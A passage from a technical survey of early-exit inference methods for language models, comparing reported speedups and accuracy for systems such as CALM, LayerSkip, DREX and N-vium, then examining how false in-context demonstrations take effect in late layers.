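where $t$ is the token's position, $N$ is the maximum output length, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the threshold falls. If $\lambda=0.8$ and $\tau=4$, the threshold is 0.82 at the start, about 0.73 halfway through and 0.72 at the end. A statistical calibration step chooses $\lambda$ to keep the loss of quality within a set limit.

The following results are for news summaries, with a limit of 0.25 on the average difference between CALM's summaries and the full model's. The last two columns compare CALM with the same model running all its layers.

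| Confidence measure | Average decoder layers | Decoder operations per token | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | 2.62 of 8 | about 2.0× | 2.57× |
| Similarity of states | 7.97 of 8 | 1.0× | 1.01× |
| Trained classifier | 4.51 of 8 | about 0.87× | 2.04× |

The fastest version used about a third of the layers but did twice as much arithmetic, because it scored all 32,128 tokens in its vocabulary at every layer it ran. It was still faster because the hardware could start the next layer while computing the scores. Schuster and colleagues estimated these speeds on Google's TPUv3 chips with one input at a time.

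CALM's highest reported speedup is 3.53×, also on summaries but with a different limit on quality. On short answers to questions, CALM used an average of 1.03 decoder layers, but the speedup was only 1.88× because reading the input took much of the total time. For summaries, an oracle that stopped at the first layer whose prediction matched the last layer's used an average of 1.53 layers.

Copying worked much less well in a later test on a decoder-only model, the type used in most current language models. For *N-vium*, Lorenc, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) trained their own version of CALM from scratch. It ran faster than a conventional model of the same size but predicted text less accurately. Adding CALM's training to an already trained model significantly reduced its accuracy.

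### LayerSkip

*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) combines a method for training models to exit early with a method for checking the tokens that early layers produce.

The training has two parts. *Layer dropout* skips layers at random, so that the model learns to rely less on the late ones. With layers numbered from 0 to $L-1$, the probability of skipping layer $l$ is

$$p_l = p_{\max}\left(2^{\,l/(L-1)}-1\right).$$

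Elhoushi and colleagues continued training Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, with $p_{\max}$ set to 0.1, so they never skipped the first layer, skipped layer 16 about 4% of the time, and skipped the last layer 10% of the time.

The *early-exit loss* penalizes wrong next-token predictions at intermediate layers, which are computed with the model's final normalization and unembedding. Later layers get more weight. Applying the loss to every layer at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so for this model each step applied it to only every eighth layer, and the set of layers rotated from step to step.

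LayerSkip's training improved the middle layers, but not enough to use them alone for open-ended answers. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, the original Llama 2 7B answered 0.06% correctly at layer 16, and the LayerSkip version answered 4.07% correctly. At the last layer, the original scored 25.1% and the LayerSkip version scored 23.2%. Llama 3 8B lost more accuracy at the last layer, where its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 60.5%.

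### Drafting and verifying

LayerSkip makes up for its weak early layers through *self-speculative decoding*. The early layers draft several tokens one after another, then the remaining layers check them all in a single pass. The system keeps the drafted tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the full model's choice, and resumes drafting from there.

In this invented example, a 32-layer model drafts four tokens with its first 8 layers:

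| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft from layer 8 | sat | on | the | hat |
| Full model | sat | on | the | mat |
| Output | sat | on | the | mat |

Drafting takes four passes through 8 layers, or 32 layer steps. Verification takes one pass through the other 24 layers, which brings the total to 56 steps. Ordinary generation would need 4 × 32 = 128 steps for the same text, so the theoretical speedup is about 2.3×. If the first drafted token had been wrong, the system would have kept only its replacement and used 56 steps to produce one token, instead of the usual 32.

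Every token still goes through every layer in this process. It saves time by running four tokens through the late layers together. A processor generating text often spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and it can use the same weights for several tokens at once. The draft and the check share one KV cache, and the check fills in the late layers' entries.

In tests on Nvidia H100 processors, the LayerSkip version of Llama 2 7B wrote news summaries 1.86 times as fast as the original. It drafted 12 tokens at a time with its first 8 layers, and the full model accepted 68.9% of them. Its summaries scored 0.078 on ROUGE-2, another measure of overlap with a reference summary, almost the same as the original's 0.079. Stopping at layer 8 without the full model's check was faster still, but the score dropped to 0.012. Across models and tasks, speedups ranged from 1.24× to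 2.16×.

### Why verification cannot correct late errors

Verification lets early exit speed up generation safely, but it rules out any gain in accuracy over the full model. If the system always picks the most probable token, each token it outputs is the one the full model would have chosen, apart from small numerical differences. When late layers turn a right answer into a wrong one, the draft may contain the right answer, but verification replaces it with the wrong one. In the earlier film review example with swapped labels, the draft from layer 3 would be "positive", and layer 4 would change it to "negative".

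A smaller experiment by Elhoushi and colleagues shows the same limit. They trained a 24-layer model to turn spoken-style requests into structured commands. Stopping at layer 18 gave 83.3% exact matches, while drafting at layer 18 and then verifying gave 82.9%. The difference may be due to chance, but verification would have removed even a real gain.

"Exact" here means that verification reproduces the verifying model's output. In this example, the verifying model was trained with LayerSkip, which had lowered its accuracy, and verification did not restore the lost accuracy. An ordinary version of the model, trained without LayerSkip, scored 85.9%.

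An early exit can correct an error introduced by later layers only if its prediction differs from the final layer's. CALM can return such a prediction because it doesn't compare the two during generation. But its trained classifier learns to exit where they agree, so any correction would be accidental.

### Batches with mixed exits

Companies that serve language models usually process many users' requests together in batches. Batching reduces the benefit of early exit in text generation too, because the tokens in a batch may need to stop at different layers.

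Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, show how much generation speed depends on reading weights. For Llama 2 70B on an Nvidia GB200, one step takes 25.4 milliseconds with 16 requests and 28.1 with 47, so nearly three times as many tokens take only about 10% longer. If even one token in the batch needs the late layers, the processor must read all of those layers' weights, and the other tokens' early exits save almost nothing. If each token has an independent 90% chance of stopping early, all tokens in a batch of 16 do so in only about 19% of steps, and all tokens in a batch of 64 do so in about 0.1%.

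A system could instead make all requests in a batch stop or continue together. Liu and colleagues tested this with a batch of 64 requests with grade-school math problems, on a LayerSkip version of Llama 2 13B that could exit after layer 15 of 40.

| Rule for the batch | Tokens that exit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No early exit | none | 26.4% |
| Each request processed alone | 50.7% | 21.6% |
| Exit only if all tokens agree | 0.5% | 25.2% |
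| Exit if most tokens agree | 83.5% | 3.2% |
| Exit if any token is ready | 100% | 2.0% |

Requiring full agreement preserves accuracy but almost never allows an exit. Majority voting forced 17% of tokens to exit before they met their own exit rule, and accuracy collapsed because these tokens became part of the context for all later tokens.

DREX, the system that Liu and colleagues built, never forces an exit. Tokens that need the late layers wait at the exit layer, and one pass through the late layers then serves all the waiting tokens. If this pass happens every $k$ steps, the theoretical speedup is

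$$S=\frac{1-p^k}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1}{1+(k-1)r},$$

where $p$ is the share of tokens that exit and $r$ is the depth of the exit as a fraction of the model. With $p=0.9$ and $r=0.25$, the best value is about 2.1×, at $k=7$. A single request on its own could reach 3.1×.

Pausing requests wastes some of the early layers' capacity, so DREX can let a waiting request continue from the exit layer's guess and check that guess in the next late pass. If 40% of these guesses are right, the formula applies with $p=0.94$, and the best speedup rises to about 2.4×. In tests on Llama 2 70B with artificial exits at these rates, DREX generated text 2.22 to 2.24 times as fast as the same model without early exit. Skipping the late layers only for tokens that were ready gained at most 7%.

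DREX verifies its guesses but not its regular exits, so it can return an early answer that the late layers would have changed. With LayerSkip models on news summaries, it was 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast as those models without early exit and lost up to 1.4 ROUGE-2 points. These speedups were 9–63% larger than those of EAGLE, which drafts tokens with a small added network, but Liu and colleagues measured each method against its own base model.

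### Reducing the cost of deciding

*SpecEE* (Xu, Pan et al., 2025) reports that scoring the full vocabulary of more than 30,000 tokens for each exit decision can take about 20% of the total time in Llama 2. SpecEE instead uses a small draft model to propose a few likely tokens. A tiny network at each exit then decides whether to stop, using only those tokens' scores, their probabilities relative to one another, and the change in those probabilities since the previous layer. A sharp rise in one candidate's probability suggests that the main model will output that token.

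SpecEE also avoids running this check at every layer. More than 70% of the time, a token's exit layer was within two layers of where one of the previous five tokens exited, so the system mainly checks layers in that range.

Llama 2 7B ran 2.25 times as fast with SpecEE as with the Hugging Face library on data-center hardware. On a laptop, it ran 2.43 times as fast with SpecEE as with llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. Xu and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.12 to checks that need less computation, 1.21 to the scheduling of those checks, and 1.66 to combining early exit with speculative decoding. The three factors multiply to 2.25, and the first two together account for only about 1.36.

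### River-LLM

In Shen and Zou's system, River-LLM, a token that exits early continues through copies of the remaining layers compressed to 4 bits per weight. These copies run about 2.4 times as fast as the originals and write their keys and values into the same cache, so it has no gaps. The method needs no training.

On math problems, Llama 3.1 8B ran an average of 2.96 of its 32 layers at full precision. The speedup would be about 10.8× if the remaining layers took no time, but the time spent running the compressed copies should reduce it to about 2.1×. Shen and Zou measured 1.78× on an Nvidia A40 with one request at a time, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.4%. Across four models and three tasks, speedups ranged from 1.53× to 2.16×.

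Compression accounts for most of this gain. A fully compressed version of the same model ran slightly faster, at 1.88×, but its accuracy was only 69.8%. With a better compression method, the fully compressed model reached 76.2%, close to River-LLM's 77.3%. River-LLM's main benefit is recovering some of the accuracy that compression loses.

River-LLM's exits are also a poor test of shallow-layer sufficiency. The system never decodes the layer where a token exits, and its exit rule estimates how much error the compressed copies of the later layers will add, not whether the answer is already available. An error that arises in the late layers will probably arise in their copies too.

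### TIDE

*TIDE* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) adds small trained networks to an existing model to select which layer's output to use. The largest throughput gain was 8.1%, for Qwen3 8B on an Nvidia A100 with eight inputs at a time. For DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, throughput rose by 6.6% with one input at a time but fell by 16.3% with eight.

TIDE runs every layer at every step to keep the cache complete and only afterwards chooses which layer's output to use, so these gains can't come from skipping layers. Jaber and Jaber attribute them to faster code and a shorter final step. In their generation test, a single math problem, 98–99% of tokens "exited early", but all of these exits were at layer 31 of 32.

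The throughput figures also seem to be for reading prompts rather than generating text. TIDE processed 1,037 tokens per second with one input at a time, roughly ten times what an A100 could generate if it read all of an 8B model's 16-bit weights for each token.

### N-vium

Lorenc and colleagues take a different approach in N-vium, which treats early predictions as part of the model's intended output. Their main version has four exits, including the last layer. At each exit $k$, a small network gives the probability $w_k$ of stopping there. The probability of reaching that exit and using it is

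$$p_k = w_k\prod_{j<k}(1-w_j),$$

and the model's prediction is the average of the four exits' predictions, weighted by $p_k$. For example, if the first exit has $w_1=0.5$ and the second $w_2=0.4$, the model uses the first 50% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Training improves this weighted average directly, with an optional penalty for using deep exits.

After an early exit, the model immediately starts on the next token. It runs the skipped layers later, together with those of a following token, so every token eventually passes through all layers and the cache is exact. This saves time in the same way as verification, but no check can overrule the early prediction.

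N-vium samples exactly from the mixture it learned, which need not match its last layer's prediction, so it is exact in a different sense from LayerSkip. In principle, it could keep a correct early answer that late layers would replace with a wrong one. But its training rewards accurate prediction of ordinary text, and Lorenc and colleagues evaluated it on speed, text prediction and standard benchmarks, none of which tests whether it does so.

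The paper's largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was 57.9% faster on an A100 than a conventional model of the same size trained on the same data, and it predicted text slightly better. The paper sometimes describes such figures as reductions in latency, but its throughput measurements fit a 1.58× speedup, or about 37% less time per token. A six-layer version was 8.3% slower than its conventional counterpart.

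A conventional model with fewer layers is a tougher comparison. Lorenc and colleagues compared a 36-layer N-vium model with a 26-layer conventional one that ran at the same speed and used the same amount of training compute. N-vium had the lower perplexity, 16.25 against 16.51, but this advantage is much smaller than one would expect from the headline speedup.

The method also seems to require training from scratch. When Lorenc and colleagues added it to Llama 3.2 1B, the model learned to send every token to the last layer.

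### Layers skipped and time saved

The table separates how much of each model runs, the speedup this would allow in theory, and the speedup measured on real hardware. Each measured speedup is relative to that system's own baseline, so these figures cannot be used to rank the systems.

| System | Model and hardware | Depth used | Theoretical speedup | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 8-layer T5, TPUv3 | 2.62 of 8 decoder layers | 3.1× for the decoder | 2.57× |
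| LayerSkip | Llama 2 7B, H100 | drafts with 8 of 32, verifies with the rest | depends on accepted drafts | 1.86× |
| DREX | Llama 2 70B, artificial exits | 90% of tokens stop at a quarter | 3.1× for one request, 2.4× in a batch | 2.22–2.24× |
| River-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B, A40 | 2.96 of 32, then compressed copies | 2.1× | 1.78× |
| TIDE | Qwen3 8B, A100 | all layers | none from skipping | 1.08× |
| N-vium | 1.5B model, A100 | all layers, some of them later | none from skipping | 1.58× |

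Some papers report only a theoretical speedup. Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference*, classify reviews by gradually adding both sentences and layers, and stop once confidence is high enough. They report speedups of 1.4× to 2.3× over the best single exit layer on simpler tasks. They calculate these by counting each sentence's pass through one layer as one operation, and do not measure time.

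Early exit can also look more effective than it is when a system combines it with other ways of saving time. *RKSC* (2026) reports a 1.62× speedup for multi-step reasoning from combining early exit with a shared cache for text common to several reasoning branches. The shared cache alone gave 1.34×. On the pass that checks each branch, the model stopped after an average of 18.4 of 28 layers, which would allow a speedup of about 1.5×, but the measured speedup was 1.26×.

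There is little evidence that companies use these methods in production. DREX runs inside vLLM, a common program for serving language models, and anyone can install TIDE, but that doesn't mean a commercial service relies on them. Shen and Zou describe early exit for language models as still largely confined to academic research. Liu and colleagues see the models as the main obstacle, because current early-exit models lose a lot of quality when they stop as often as in DREX's fastest tests.

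## How much newer language models can skip

Researchers have tested most early-exit methods on older language models, especially Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Wei and colleagues examined whether newer models can also stop early without extra training and concluded that these models have less opportunity to do so. Their measurements support this for Meta's Llama models but not for every model family.

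### A score for each layer

The *skip ratio* of an exit after layer $l$ is the share of the model's $L$ layers that the exit avoids:

$$w_l = \frac{L-l}{L}.$$

Wei and colleagues combine this with $S_l$, which measures how closely the layer's prediction resembles the final one. They apply the model's unembedding to the layer, compute the cosine similarity between the resulting token scores and the final layer's, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The *adaptability score* of the layer is

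$$A_l = S_l^{\alpha}\, w_l^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of similarity against savings. A model's overall score is the average over all layers before the last.

In a 32-layer model, an exit after layer 24 has a skip ratio of 0.25. If its similarity $S$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the exit scores $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.25}$, or about 0.47. An exit after layer 8 with a similarity of 0.3 would probably give a useless prediction, but it gets the same score because $0.3 \times 0.75$ is also 0.225.

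Wei and colleagues do not report the value of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a 32-layer model in which every layer perfectly matched the final prediction would average 0.67. A model whose intermediate scores had a cosine similarity of zero with the final ones would still average 0.47, assuming the rescaling turns a cosine of zero into 0.5. Fifteen of the study's 19 scores lie between 0.41 and 0.54, so differences of a few hundredths are hard to interpret.

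Cosine similarity can also be high when two layers prefer different answers. Suppose an earlier layer scores two answers 10 and 11, and the final layer scores them 11 and 10. The similarity between the two sets of scores is 0.995. Subtracting 10 from every score would lower the similarity to zero without changing the probabilities.

### The oracle test

Wei and colleagues checked the score against actual exits using an oracle that runs the whole model for each token. It finds the first layer whose similarity to the final layer reaches a threshold and outputs that layer's top token. For each model and dataset, they searched for the threshold that skipped the most layers without lowering accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Every layer still runs, so the cache has no gaps, and the results count the layers a system could skip but don't measure time saved.

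| Model | MMLU accuracy, full → early exit | MMLU skip ratio | GSM8K accuracy, full → early exit | GSM8K skip ratio | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% → 38% | 4.69% | 21% → 17% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% → 52% | 0.18% | 37% → 33% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% → 73% | 0.32% | 85% → 82% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24% → 24% | 0% | 53% → 53% | 0% | 0.36 |
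| Qwen3 8B | 41% → 39% | 0.10% | 54% → 51% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74% → 69% | 7.26% | 61% → 57% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

On MMLU, Llama 2 7B skipped an average of only 1.5 of its 32 layers per token, and Llama 3 8B skipped only about one layer every 17 tokens.

Ranking the six models by overall score gives the same order as ranking them by skip ratio on GSM8K, and only Qwen3 8B is out of place on MMLU. But the score is a poor guide to how much a model skips. Llama 2 7B scores just 0.01 more than Qwen3 8B, yet it skipped more than 40 times as much on MMLU.

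The study used only 100 prompts from each dataset, so the allowed loss of accuracy is five answers, which is a larger share of a weak model's correct answers than of a strong model's. On GSM8K, Llama 2 7B went from 21 correct answers to 17, losing about a fifth of them, while Llama 4 Scout went from 85 to 82, losing less than 4%. This may explain part of the older model's advantage. Qwen2 7B's MMLU result shows very little, because its accuracy with all layers was no better than guessing among four options.

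### An uneven decline

Meta's models are consistent with the main finding. The score fell from 0.52 for Llama 2 7B to between 0.44 and 0.46 for the 8B versions of Llama 3, then rose slightly to 0.47 for Llama 4 Scout. Several other models from 2025, including Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 8B, scored between 0.42 and 0.44.

Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models rose instead, from 0.36 for Qwen2 7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.51 for Qwen3 8B, which is almost the same as Llama 2 7B's score. GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI released in 2025, has the highest score in the study. The evidence therefore supports a decline within the Llama family and low scores for many recent models, but not a steady decline from one generation to the next.

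Older models can also settle late, at least by a strict measure. While calibrating TIDE, Jaber and Jaber counted a token as settled once its residual stream had a cosine similarity above 0.98 with the final one. Every token in Qwen3 8B settled only at the last checkpoint before the end, layer 35 of 36. Every token in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, also settled only at the last checkpoint, layer 11 of 12.

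### Size and architecture

In most cases, larger models within the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families scored higher. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers often train small models to imitate the largest one in a family, which leaves less redundancy in each of the small models' layers. They conclude that early exit remains promising for *dense* models (those that use all their weights for every token) with more than 20 billion parameters. That conclusion is based only on the score, because their oracle test included no dense model larger than 8 billion parameters.

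Hu and colleagues found a slight trend in the opposite direction. In their Qwen2.5 models, the logit lens approached the final output at a greater relative depth as model size increased. The two studies use different measures and models, so the effect of size remains unsettled.

Wei and colleagues also compared three architectures, with one model for each:

- Qwen3 8B, a dense transformer
- Qwen3 30B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which activates only some of its MLPs for each token
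- Mamba-Codestral 7B, a *state space model*, which carries information along the text in a running state instead of using attention

Each layer's similarity to the final layer rose most smoothly in the dense model. Wei and colleagues judge mixture-of-experts models less suitable for early exit than dense models, and state space models the least suitable.

The paper's other results weaken this ranking. GPT-OSS 20B is itself a mixture-of-experts model, and a 7B Mamba 2 model scored 0.48, above every Llama 3 model without exit training. With one model per architecture, differences in size and training could easily explain the ranking.

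GPT-OSS 20B may score well partly because its token scores share a large component across all layers, which would raise their cosine similarity. That would explain why its token scores resemble the final ones at nearly every depth while its ten leading candidates change much more. It can't be the whole explanation, because the model also skipped the most layers in the oracle test.

### Longer pretraining

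Wei and colleagues compared versions of Pythia 12B from different stages of pretraining, which was possible because Pythia's developers, unlike most, released enough intermediate versions. Early in pretraining, similarity to the final layer rose almost linearly with depth. By the end, it stayed low through the middle layers and rose only near the top, which makes early exit less reliable.

This may help explain the difference between Llama 2, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and Llama 3, which it trained on about 15 trillion. But Pythia's training ended at roughly 300 billion tokens, so the experiment does not cover that range.

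Kim and Lim's *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) offers indirect support. They measured how much a layer's contribution to the residual stream changes when an earlier layer is removed, as a fraction of the contribution's size when both layers are present. For neighboring layers in Pythia 6.9B, this ratio averaged 0.30 before training and 0.54 in the last version they tested. It rose in all seven models they studied, including OLMo and Amber models.

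Layers thus depend more on one another as training proceeds. This finding does not test early exit, however. In Pythia 410M, the strongest dependence developed among layers in the early middle of the network, and an early-exit system would still run most of those layers.

### Post-training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Wei and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 4B approached its final prediction in later layers than the base version.

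*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, measuring the KL divergence between the prediction decoded at each layer and the model's final prediction. In the late layers, the instruction-tuned models were further from their final predictions than the base models were from theirs.

More confident final predictions could produce such a gap by themselves, so Zhou matched tokens by the two versions' final confidence. The instruction-tuned models' divergence was still higher by 0.43 nats with the logit lens and 0.76 with the tuned lens (a nat is the unit of KL divergence computed with natural logarithms). The chat format accounted for part of the effect. When both versions processed the same text, the difference was 1.18 nats with the format and 0.55 without it.

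Zhou also moved MLPs from instruction-tuned models into their base versions. Late MLPs increased the divergence near the end by an average of 0.34 nats, while early and middle ones slightly reduced it. However, *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned late layers had about three times as much effect when the earlier layers were instruction-tuned too.

Hu and colleagues' figures suggest that the delay can be small. For Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, their two logit-lens measures placed the base and instruction-tuned versions within one layer of each other on all three tasks. Those measures use coarse cutoffs, so they could miss the kind of change Zhou found.

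Behavior that post-training adds, including safety behavior, may be lost when a system skips late layers.

### A less demanding oracle

Wei and colleagues' oracle could skip less than 5% of the layers, but other oracles could skip far more. In *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*, Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024) looked for the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, this match came on average at layer 23.5 for translation, 21.1 for news summaries and 20.7 for questions about stories. An oracle could therefore skip roughly a quarter to a third of the layers and produce the same text.

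Unlike the other oracle, Wei and colleagues' oracle exits as soon as a layer's scores are similar enough to the final ones, even if the top token is different. Raising the similarity threshold prevents these mistakes but also rejects layers whose top token already matches the final one. Their skip ratios are therefore not true upper bounds, although the paper presents them that way.

Qwen3 8B also seems to reach its final prediction fairly late. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks*, tested it on 5,000 prompts that ask for a decision, such as yes or no. A layer's prediction rarely matched the final one before layer 23 of 36, and matches generally became more common in deeper layers. This is only weak evidence that newer models leave less room for early exit than Llama 2, because these prompts require the answer immediately,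 while ordinary text contains many easy tokens.

On a separate set of 231 questions, Qwen3 8B had 36.8% accuracy when stopped at layer 23, compared with 70.6% when run in full. Guan and colleagues then used a trained converter to pass the layer-23 vectors into the later layers of the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. This raised accuracy to 64.5%, compared with 48.1% for the small model alone. Layer 23 therefore holds much of the information needed for the answer, but the 8B model's own output step cannot yet decode it.

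Guan and colleagues also trained a rule to choose at each layer whether to continue, exit or switch to the small model. It switched on 219 questions and exited directly on only 12. Accuracy was 71.9%, and the average response took 14.9% less time. On this task, the remaining computation could be moved to the small model but seldom skipped.

### What training can recover

Wei and colleagues included no models trained for early exit in their oracle test, but their list of scores includes some. Llama 3 8B scored 0.46 before LayerSkip's training and 0.54 after it, higher than Llama 2 7B's score. A low score therefore reflects how a developer trained the model, and further training can raise it.

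Training a model to predict from every layer can reduce its accuracy. Shan and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, this way. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the speedup with an ideal exit rule rose from 1.48× to 2.59×, and accuracy hardly changed. On a smaller dataset for a similar task, the speedup rose from 2.07× to 2.93×, but accuracy fell from 72.6% to 67.9%. The training also made it easier for ordinary exit rules to find a suitable layer.

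Newer models can skip more if they don't have to stop at a single layer. FlexiDepth, a method that adds small trained networks to Llama 3 8B, lets each token bypass individual layers in the second half of the model. Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki (2026) report in *vSkipper* that FlexiDepth skips an average of 8 of the 32 layers. Accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 points on GSM8K and by about 8 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but did not fall on a test of conversational questions. Shen and Zou's River-LLM runs compressed copies of the layers it appears to skip, so it is not a further example.

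### Why a low skip ratio does not rule out protection

Wei and colleagues' oracle, like others based on agreement with the final layer, will often reject a right answer that late layers replace with a wrong one. Their standard test prompts also contain no deliberately false demonstrations, so the results don't show how often an early exit could correct an error.

If a model settles on its answer late, that could still limit how well early exit protects it from misleading context. When the correct answer becomes readable only in the last few layers, an earlier exit can't return it. Early exit can protect such a model only if the misleading text takes effect even later, or if a better readout finds the correct answer sooner.

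## Why false demonstrations take effect in late layers

All eleven language models that Halawi and colleagues (ICLR 2024) studied were more accurate at an intermediate layer than at the last one when given false demonstrations. The size of the effect varied widely. Even in GPT-J, the model they analyzed most closely, stopping early recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the false demonstrations.

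### The experiment

The models have between 410 million and 20 billion parameters. Eight are base models: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, four sizes of Pythia, and Llama 2 7B. The other three are instruction-tuned versions of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The fourteen datasets cover sentiment, hate speech, paraphrases, topics, and whether one sentence follows from another. Halawi and colleagues also wrote a toy task, Unnatural, in which the model sorts words into animals, sports, and plants or vegetables.

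For each model and dataset, they built 1,000 prompts with up to 40 demonstrations, or up to 20 for GPT2-XL, which accepts less text. They compared correct labels with three kinds of false ones:

- *Permuted labels* give every class another class's label throughout the prompt. All business articles might have the label "sports", for example, and all sports articles the label "world".
- *Random labels* assign each demonstration a label by chance.
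- *Half-correct labels* mix correct and permuted labels equally.

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's calibrated accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with permuted labels than with correct labels, 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower with half-correct labels. The gap for permuted labels grew with the number of demonstrations on most datasets.

On the nine datasets with more than two labels, GPT-J gave the permuted label about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as with none. So a good part of its accuracy loss came from following the demonstrated pattern rather than from errors unrelated to that pattern.

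### Critical layers

Halawi and colleagues then decoded every layer with the logit lens. With correct demonstrations, accuracy tended to rise with depth. With permuted labels, it rose similarly through the early layers, then fell. They call the point where the two accuracy curves separate the *critical layer*, and locate it where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, the critical layer was between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

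"Late" is a loose description of this point. The curves separate halfway through GPT-J's 28 layers, around layer 9 of 32 in Pythia 6.9B, and between layers 10 and 13 of 44 in the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX. A system that allows exits only from the halfway point onward, as Wynn and colleagues' does, would stop the latter two models after the false labels had begun to take effect. It could still be more accurate than the full model, because accuracy keeps falling after the critical layer.

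The next table gives one exit layer for each model and the number of tasks, out of 16, on which stopping at that layer beat running the whole model when the labels were permuted. The tasks are the 14 datasets and two toy tasks.

| Model | Layers | Exit after layer | Tasks improved (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 48 | 36 | 13 |
| GPT-J | 28 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 44 | 27 | 14 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 14 | 11 |
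| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 13 | 12 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5 | 11 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT2-XL, instruction-tuned | 48 | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-J, instruction-tuned | 28 | 17 | 13 |
| GPT-NeoX, instruction-tuned | 44 | 32 | 11 |

The results for GPT-J and Llama 2 are hard to explain by chance. A score of 11 out of 16 is much weaker evidence, since a fair coin flipped 16 times lands heads at least 11 times about 10% of the time. The exit layers also follow no common rule. If Halawi and colleagues picked them after seeing the curves, the counts overstate how well a system would do if it had to choose its layer in advance.

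The pattern also depends on the prompt format. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, accuracy with permuted labels rose and then fell across the layers for ten of the 15 formats tested. Four showed no such pattern, and one gave poor results even with correct labels. Without calibration, accuracy at the early layers was noisier and sometimes no better than chance, but overthinking still appeared on most datasets.

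### How much accuracy an early exit recovers

Halawi and colleagues removed every layer after layer 30 in GPT2-XL, layer 16 in GPT-J and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX, and averaged each model's results over the fourteen datasets. The last column is calculated from their averages.

| Model | Permuted labels: full → early | Correct labels: full → early | Gap: full → early | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
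| GPT-J | 37.4% → 47.7% | 65.5% → 64.0% | 28.1 → 16.3 points | 42% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% → 44.6% | 54.2% → 53.7% | 12.2 → 9.1 points | 26% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% → 46.1% | 61.7% → 62.2% | 16.5 → 16.1 points | 2% |

Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. GPT-J's gain of 10.3 points with permuted labels is far larger, but the gains of 2.7 points for GPT2-XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX could be noise.

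Even with early exit, GPT-J was wrong on more than half of the inputs when given permuted labels. Its accuracy was more than 16 points below the roughly 65% it reached with correct labels, which is the level full protection would have restored.

The share of the gap closed also flatters the method slightly, because losing accuracy on correct prompts shrinks the gap as well. In GPT-J, 1.5 of the 11.8 points closed came from that loss. A fairer question is how common false demonstrations must be before the exit is worthwhile. If a share $q$ of prompts has permuted labels and the rest are correct, GPT-J gains on average when

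$$10.3\,q > 1.5\,(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above about 13%. Below that, always stopping at layer 16 does more harm than good.

### Attention or MLPs?

To find out whether the false label enters through the attention heads or the MLPs, Halawi and colleagues removed each separately from the same late layers.

Removing only the late attention heads from GPT-J gave 47.6% accuracy with permuted labels, almost the same as removing the late layers entirely. Removing only the late MLPs gave 38.0%, hardly better than the full model's 37.4%. In GPT2-XL, removing only the late heads gave 46.1%, slightly better than removing the late layers entirely.

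GPT-NeoX does not fit this account. Removing its late attention heads lowered accuracy with permuted labels from 45.2% to 44.4%. Removing its late MLPs closed 27% of the gap, but only because accuracy with correct labels fell by 4.9 points. Accuracy with permuted labels also fell slightly. None of the three removals improved GPT-NeoX by clearly more than the noise.

### False induction heads

An ordinary *induction head* continues repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier in the prompt and "A" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "B" and raises the probability that "B" comes next. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) places these heads mostly in the early and middle layers of Pythia and similar models.

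Halawi and colleagues looked in later layers for a more abstract kind of induction head that matches classes of input instead of identical words. A *false induction head* attends to the labels of earlier demonstrations, especially labels that follow inputs of the same class as the current one, and raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

The *prefix-matching score* measures the first two properties:

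$$PM = \sum_{i:\,c_i = c} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,c_i \neq c} a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the head's attention from the current input to the label of demonstration $i$, $c_i$ is the true class of that demonstration's input, $c$ is the true class of the current input, and $K$ is the number of labels.

In this invented example, the prompt ends with "carrot", and the labels are permuted so that vegetables count as sports.

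| Demonstration | Same class as "carrot"? | Attention, head A | Attention, head B |
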